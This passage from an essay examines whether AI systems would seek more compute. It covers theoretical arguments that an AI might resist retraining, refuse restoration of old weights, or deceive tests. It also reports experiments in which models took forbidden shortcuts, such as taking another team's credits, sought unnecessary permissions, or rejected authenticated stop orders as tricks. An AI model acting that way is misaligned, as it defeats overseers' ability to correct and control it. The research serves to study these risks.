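The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He modelled an economy without voluntary trade, in which stronger agents take resources from weaker ones. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no power but can spend resources on becoming stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps getting stronger until it has taken all of them.

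Gans also assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources too. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would never switch the specialist on.

The paperclip AI would still switch on research specialists, because they would have no power to take anything from it. Suppose it has 100 kg of wire and uses 1 gram per clip, so it can make 100,000 clips. If a research AI used up 10 kg to find a way of making clips with half the wire, the remaining 90 kg would make 180,000. If the paperclip AI switched on a power specialist instead, it would make none. So even in this model, the AI seeks enhancement, but not from an agent that could overpower it.

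Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could tell the power specialist to hand over the power it had gathered and then switch itself off. He argued that the specialist could never be completely sure its job was done, so it might keep gathering power in case it needed more.

Salib questions two of the model's assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialists, and that it can't solve alignment. Gans admitted that the argument fails if a single AI can learn to gain power while binding itself to its original goals. The first assumption also looks doubtful for an AI that only wants to run on more servers, since it wouldn't need to create another agent.

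### Enhancements that leave goals alone

Retraining is the clearest case for Salib's argument because it changes the weights that hold an AI's learned goals. A backup of the old weights helps only if someone other than the new version decides whether to restore them, since the new version has its own goals to preserve and may refuse to go back. The old version could test the new one first, but a successor with different goals might behave well until the tests were over.

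Running the same program for longer is much less risky for an AI's goals than changing the program. A chess program on a faster chip can examine more positions, but its goal is still to win at chess. Salib treats better hardware as a limited, fairly low-risk form of self-improvement, and suggests that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. However, an AI that can rent servers could get more computing power without building a factory.

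Copies are an intermediate case. They start with identical goals, but those goals may refer to the agent itself. Two copies of a sales program can cooperate if each wants the company to sell more, but they are rivals if each wants to make the most sales itself. Salib expects goals that refer to the agent itself to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. Copies that start with a shared goal could still develop different ones as they receive different instructions, or behave as a group in ways that none of them intended, as companies and governments sometimes do. An agent could reduce these risks by giving each copy one short task and then deleting the copy.

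Longer reasoning might also change what an agent values. Suppose an AI distributes a charity's money with instructions to help the poor. After ten minutes of reasoning, it funds a clinic, but after ten hours it concludes that people not yet born count too and puts the money into an investment fund for them. It may have found a better way to achieve the same goal, worked out what an unclear goal meant, or replaced the goal with another. Even the AI might not be able to tell which. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent may not fully understand its own goals, and Bostrom suggests that this is why people often let their values drift.

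In a language model, such a change is usually temporary. The weights stay the same while the model reasons, so its conclusions don't affect later tasks unless someone saves them or uses them for training. An agent that keeps permanent notes could drift further. Salib adds that very large increases in speed might change an agent's priorities. A simulated human brain that ran thousands of times faster than normal would find the outside world painfully slow, and might lose interest in much of what the original person cared about. An agent worried about this could add speed gradually and check the results, though it might not notice a slow drift.

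Salib's argument therefore weakens the case for expecting an AI to seek compute to retrain itself or build a more capable successor. How strongly it counts against making copies depends on whether the copies' goals refer to themselves. It counts much less against seeking compute to run longer, run faster or use better tools, and these safer forms of enhancement could still matter a great deal. Chalmers thought that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

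Fear of retraining could even increase an AI's demand for compute. During the pause that Salib predicts, the AI would be trying to solve alignment, and more running time would help.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Surveys about personality-altering drugs suggest that people also tend to accept help more readily when it leaves them the same person than when it changes them. In the forum post on alignment and self-improvement, the writer would refuse a brain chip that increased intelligence but ended all concern for family. An AI that used extra servers but avoided retraining would be making a similar distinction.

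But people don't always protect their goals. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that some people seek spiritual or drug-induced experiences to change what they want. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child once it arrives. An AI that strictly preserved its goals would refuse changes like these unless they served the goals it already had.

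An AI's reluctance would also have a different source from a person's. People usually want to survive and go on feeling like themselves, as well as achieve their goals, and few would agree to die so that a more capable person could finish their work. By contrast, Salib notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a successor that shared its highest priorities perfectly.

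## Where would an AI's appetite for compute come from?

People put off studying partly because hard thinking is unpleasant and the rewards are years away. An AI system might have no such discomfort or impatience, or it might have habits that work in much the same way. To guess which, we need to know where its motives would come from.

### Three ways to predict an AI's motives

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a very intelligent AI would want:

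- Design: if designers can reliably give an AI a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal.
- Inheritance: an AI copied from a human mind may keep that person's motives.
- Convergent reasons: if instrumental convergence holds, we can predict some of what an AI will pursue without knowing its final goals.

Bostrom used "inheritance" to mean copying a person's goals through a detailed simulation of their brain, and he warned that the copying might corrupt those goals. Today's language models inherit from people much more loosely. They learn to predict huge amounts of text, mostly written by people, and developers then train them further with examples and rewards. A model trained on thousands of complaints about tax forms can imitate how people talk about boring work, but it may have no tendency to avoid such work itself.

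Design, inheritance and convergent reasons can all lead to the same behaviour. When a research agent asks for more servers, its developers may have told it to, it may be imitating researchers who complain about slow computers, or it may have worked out that more servers would let it finish sooner. We can tell these causes apart only by changing the situation. If extra servers no longer help with the task, an agent that wanted them to finish sooner should stop asking, while one that was imitating researchers might continue.

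### Habits learned from human text

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values from text but not the drives behind them. A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, because evolution eliminated the animals that didn't. Heylighen thinks language models are more like a river, which does nothing to refill itself when it runs dry. They produce text for people, take their goals from users' prompts, and have no drive of their own to survive or gather resources.

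A prompt can give an AI system a goal, and that goal can give it a reason to get more compute. If a user asks an agent to screen a million molecules by Friday, for example, the agent has a use for more processors. The lack of an evolved drive removes one possible source of an appetite for compute, but Omohundro and Bostrom didn't rely on evolution.

Heylighen also rejects the convergence argument. He argues that there are too many possible combinations of circumstances for any physical computer to calculate the value of every option, and concludes that no agent could reason its way to the instrumental goals Bostrom describes. This conclusion seems too strong. People can't calculate the value of every option either, but they save money because it has so many uses. A bounded agent could follow a similar rule of thumb about compute, and its inability to work everything out would give it a reason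 to want more.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives human text a larger role. Models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a value without caring about it, and he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them properly.

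Carlsmith thinks AI systems that have sought power in experiments have mostly done so for reasons a person can recognise, such as being helpful, playing a role or completing the task. He adds that some cases might reflect a drive for power or survival for its own sake.

Even if models copy human motives, it is hard to say whose. Their training text describes people who never read a book, but also workaholics, misers and fictional computers that take over the world. Experiments on how models behave are therefore more useful than guesses based on that text.

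### Do models avoid effort?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for something like the human reluctance to make an effort. They let each model choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then made it do the one it chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The longer version had twice as many items, for example 160 words to sort instead of 80.

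Even when the tasks required the same amount of writing, the models usually chose the shorter version more often if the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models. Among models that reason before they answer, the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks but also longer creative ones, so they seemed to be avoiding tedious work rather than work in general.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose, whether or not the model feels anything. They doubt that training explains the preference against tedious tasks, because developers often reward models for doing them. Models may have picked it up from people's complaints about drudgery. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes might also make the same choices, because sorting 160 words gives it more chances to make a mistake than sorting 80, and a crossword clue is harder to get plainly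 wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers let models write freely, then worked out what questions would have prompted that writing. The models almost always chose to answer these questions over ones that real people had asked. Probably nobody designed this preference, so a preference for more compute could also appear without anyone intending it.

Asking models how much effort they like to make would be easier, but their answers might not be informative. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether models can describe their own motivation, or whether their descriptions predict what they will do.

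Some apparent laziness probably comes from training. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to be brief even when users asked for more. It attributes this to developers, who had probably penalised long answers because earlier models were too wordy.

Models can also be hasty. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested them in a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it acts, wasted fewer attempts on existing combinations than conventional models did, and its performance was close to people's. Developers may therefore be able to train some of the haste away. But acting too soon in a game isn't the same as having a high discount rate, since a hasty player may care just as much about next year's results as about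 today's.

### Rewards that lengthen reasoning

Training can also make a model think for longer without anyone asking it to. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early example in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked whether the final answers were right. The program gave a reward for a correct answer and another for using the required format. The training method then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

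(reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and every attempt uses the correct format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely and text like that in the low-scoring ones less likely.

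The formula doesn't include length. But longer attempts can be right more often, and when they are, training makes them more common. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning grew steadily longer, and its average score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Partway through, the model suddenly started to use the word "wait" much more. Researchers later added the same word by hand to make another model keep thinking.

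At first, the developers limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens. After about 8,200 training steps they doubled the limit, and both the length of the answers and the scores jumped. The model used more compute as soon as it could, but this doesn't necessarily mean it would seek more. It had no way to raise the limit itself, and nothing in its training rewarded it for trying.

### Penalties that shorten it

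Long answers take a lot of compute to produce, so developers also train models to be brief. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent methods. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token limit set for the problem. The developers of another model, Inkling, penalised every token.

A hypothetical example shows how much the charge matters. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and longer reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, with diminishing returns.

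| Tokens of reasoning | Average reward with no charge | With a charge of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | With a charge of 0.10 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

Of the lengths in the table, training would favour 8,000 tokens with no charge, 4,000 with the small charge and 2,000 with the large one. Developers can therefore make a model seem thorough or lazy by changing only the charge. Without it, the model might have no cost *c* for running time in the cost-benefit test.

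However, a model may learn a habit of writing more or less without learning to judge when more thinking is worthwhile. Many developers now let users choose how much effort a model puts in. Sun and colleagues compared these settings in eight models on mathematics, science and programming tasks. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. A sensible bounded agent would have stopped early on these tasks, but higher settings tended to multiply a model's effort whether or not the task needed it.

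Letting models choose their own setting after reading the task had no consistent advantage over choosing settings at random. It worked better to start with the lowest setting and switch to the highest only if a check showed that the answer was wrong. For every model and set of tasks, this approach solved at least as many problems as always using the highest setting, and it usually cost less. But it requires a reliable check, which many real tasks lack.

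These results are evidence against the view that today's models will seek compute because they have worked out its value. A model that can't tell when a task needs more thinking probably can't judge well whether it needs more servers. People make similar mistakes, such as setting reminders they don't need, but tiredness and boredom give them some feedback.

More effort also changed how the models worked. On some programming tasks, the correct repair was hidden in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read it in 16 percent of tasks at the low effort setting and 75 percent at the extra-high setting. An agent that searches its surroundings this thoroughly might be more likely to find spare computing power, although the researchers didn't test that.

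Models would probably develop a tendency to acquire compute only if they were trained on tasks where acquiring it helps them succeed. Neither long reasoning nor a habit of brevity amounts to such a tendency. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing large data jobs quickly and let it rent servers. Successful attempts will often include renting servers, so training will encourage the agent to rent them. It might then rent servers for jobs that don't need them, much as the AI in Salib's example kept collecting keys after it had enough.

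### What developers tell models to want

Developers have thought about this possibility. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, told models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating compute. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude told the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the spec's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

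A rule against pursuing compute for its own sake still allows a model to use compute for its work. If a user asks for a large simulation and provides a cloud account, the model has a reason and permission to rent servers. Instructions like these are probably the most common reason AI systems seek compute today. It is less clear what a model should do if the simulation is running late and another department has idle servers that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intended.

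Bostrom's first way of predicting motives works only if designers succeed in giving a system the motives they want, and writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it as intended. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models look after a Linux computer and sometimes sent them a security alert, with the correct authentication code, telling them to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 still rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts because it judged that they were tricks. Such suspicion is useful in an administrator, but here it led the model to ignore a genuine order.

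### When extra resources would help

That experiment mainly tested whether models would take more resources or permissions than their work required. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a row, such as setting up a server, and the models completed or abandoned 2,800 tasks in total. An AI judge read the records, and Azarm and colleagues used human reviews to correct its results. After correction, the models sought unnecessary power of any kind in between 0 and about 5.6 percent of tasks. Even before correction, the judge had found them taking unnecessary resources in 0.87 percent of tasks on average.

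Some of these cases were probably confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it often finished one task and started the next without waiting for instructions. The judge could at least recognise power-seeking, since it flagged every run in which the researchers told a model to seek power.

Grok 4 Fast, the model that sought power least often, was also one of the least persistent, tending to give up on difficult tasks after four or five steps. Tasks that took models 16 to 20 steps led to power-seeking about nine times as often as tasks that took five or fewer. The difference may partly reflect confused models taking longer, but it suggests a link with human restraint. An agent that gives up easily has little occasion to look for more compute, much as a student who leaves an exam early has little occasion to cheat.

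In *SysAdmin*, models could do their work without extra power. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied how much extra power would help. They gave ten models seven office jobs in a simulated computer system. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one job, a model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and could ask for an extension or take credits from another team. In another, it had to run a program on scarce AI chips, and could apply for priority or use someone else's account.

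Each job had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. Models took the shortcut in 86 of these runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate also differed greatly between versions.

| Version of the jobs | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Official route open, shortcut forbidden | 1.9% |
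| The same, but success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Official route open, shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Official route open, shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Official route blocked, shortcut forbidden | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route made the shortcut necessary and raised the rate at which models took it by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it much more often if it was useful. We would expect this if they used it as a means to an end, and it is harder to explain as imitation of people. Models that took the shortcut had usually tried the official route first.

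Even when the official route was blocked, models did not take the shortcut in more than four out of five runs. In the budget job, for example, GPT-5.5 reported that it was short of credits and left the work unfinished. But GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

The results for resources were mixed. Three jobs, including the budget job, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four produced only 13 cases in 960 runs, and they included the AI chip job, which came closest to taking compute directly.

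### Obedience or lack of appetite?

Most versions of these tasks measure whether a model will break a rule to get something useful, not how much it wants that thing. Just as someone who never steals may still love money, a model could follow every rule and still use all the compute it was allowed.

The versions that permitted the shortcut are therefore the most informative about appetite. In them, models could take extra resources or other advantages without breaking a rule, but they did so in only 8.1 percent of runs. They had little need to, since the official route nearly always worked. The result suggests that these models don't collect useful things whenever they can, but it doesn't show what they would do if extra resources made their work much better.

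The jobs were also short. In *SysAdmin*, a model had at most 25 steps for each task. An agent with so few decisions left has a very small *n* in the cost-benefit test, so it would seldom benefit from acquiring more compute, even if it weighed the costs and benefits perfectly. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing models on work that lasts for days or weeks, when control over a computer could become more valuable.

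Small samples can also miss rare behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each took no shortcuts in 168 runs. If the runs were independent, each model's true rate could still be as high as about 1.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent would take the shortcut about 18,000 times in a million similar jobs.

### Stopping after the first attempt

Models may also fail to use compute they already have. Epoch AI tests them on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require models to gather context and use tools, as the staff do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November results (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and in research tasks they tended to rely on their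 first attempts and reuse existing ideas.

On the programming tasks, by contrast, models at high effort settings checked their work repeatedly. One likely reason is that tests can show whether a program works, while a mediocre research plan produces no error message. Training on problems with clear answers may teach a model to look for one kind of mistake and miss others. Length penalties could also discourage a second draft.

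If these models stopped because they didn't notice what was wrong with their work, they underestimated *g*, the average gain per decision, like someone who skips an evening class because they think they already know the subject. Their restraint could then disappear as they became better judges of their own work. Bostrom expects convergent reasons to predict behaviour better as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

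A more direct test of appetite would give an agent permission to use spare servers. Researchers could vary the servers' cost and usefulness, and leave them available after the task was finished. An agent that wanted compute only for the task should use less when it was expensive or useless, and stop when the work was done. Continuing to gather servers afterwards would suggest a more general appetite. But Bostrom's paperclip maker could also keep gathering them to recheck that it had made exactly 32 paperclips, so the researchers would need to see what the agent used the servers for.
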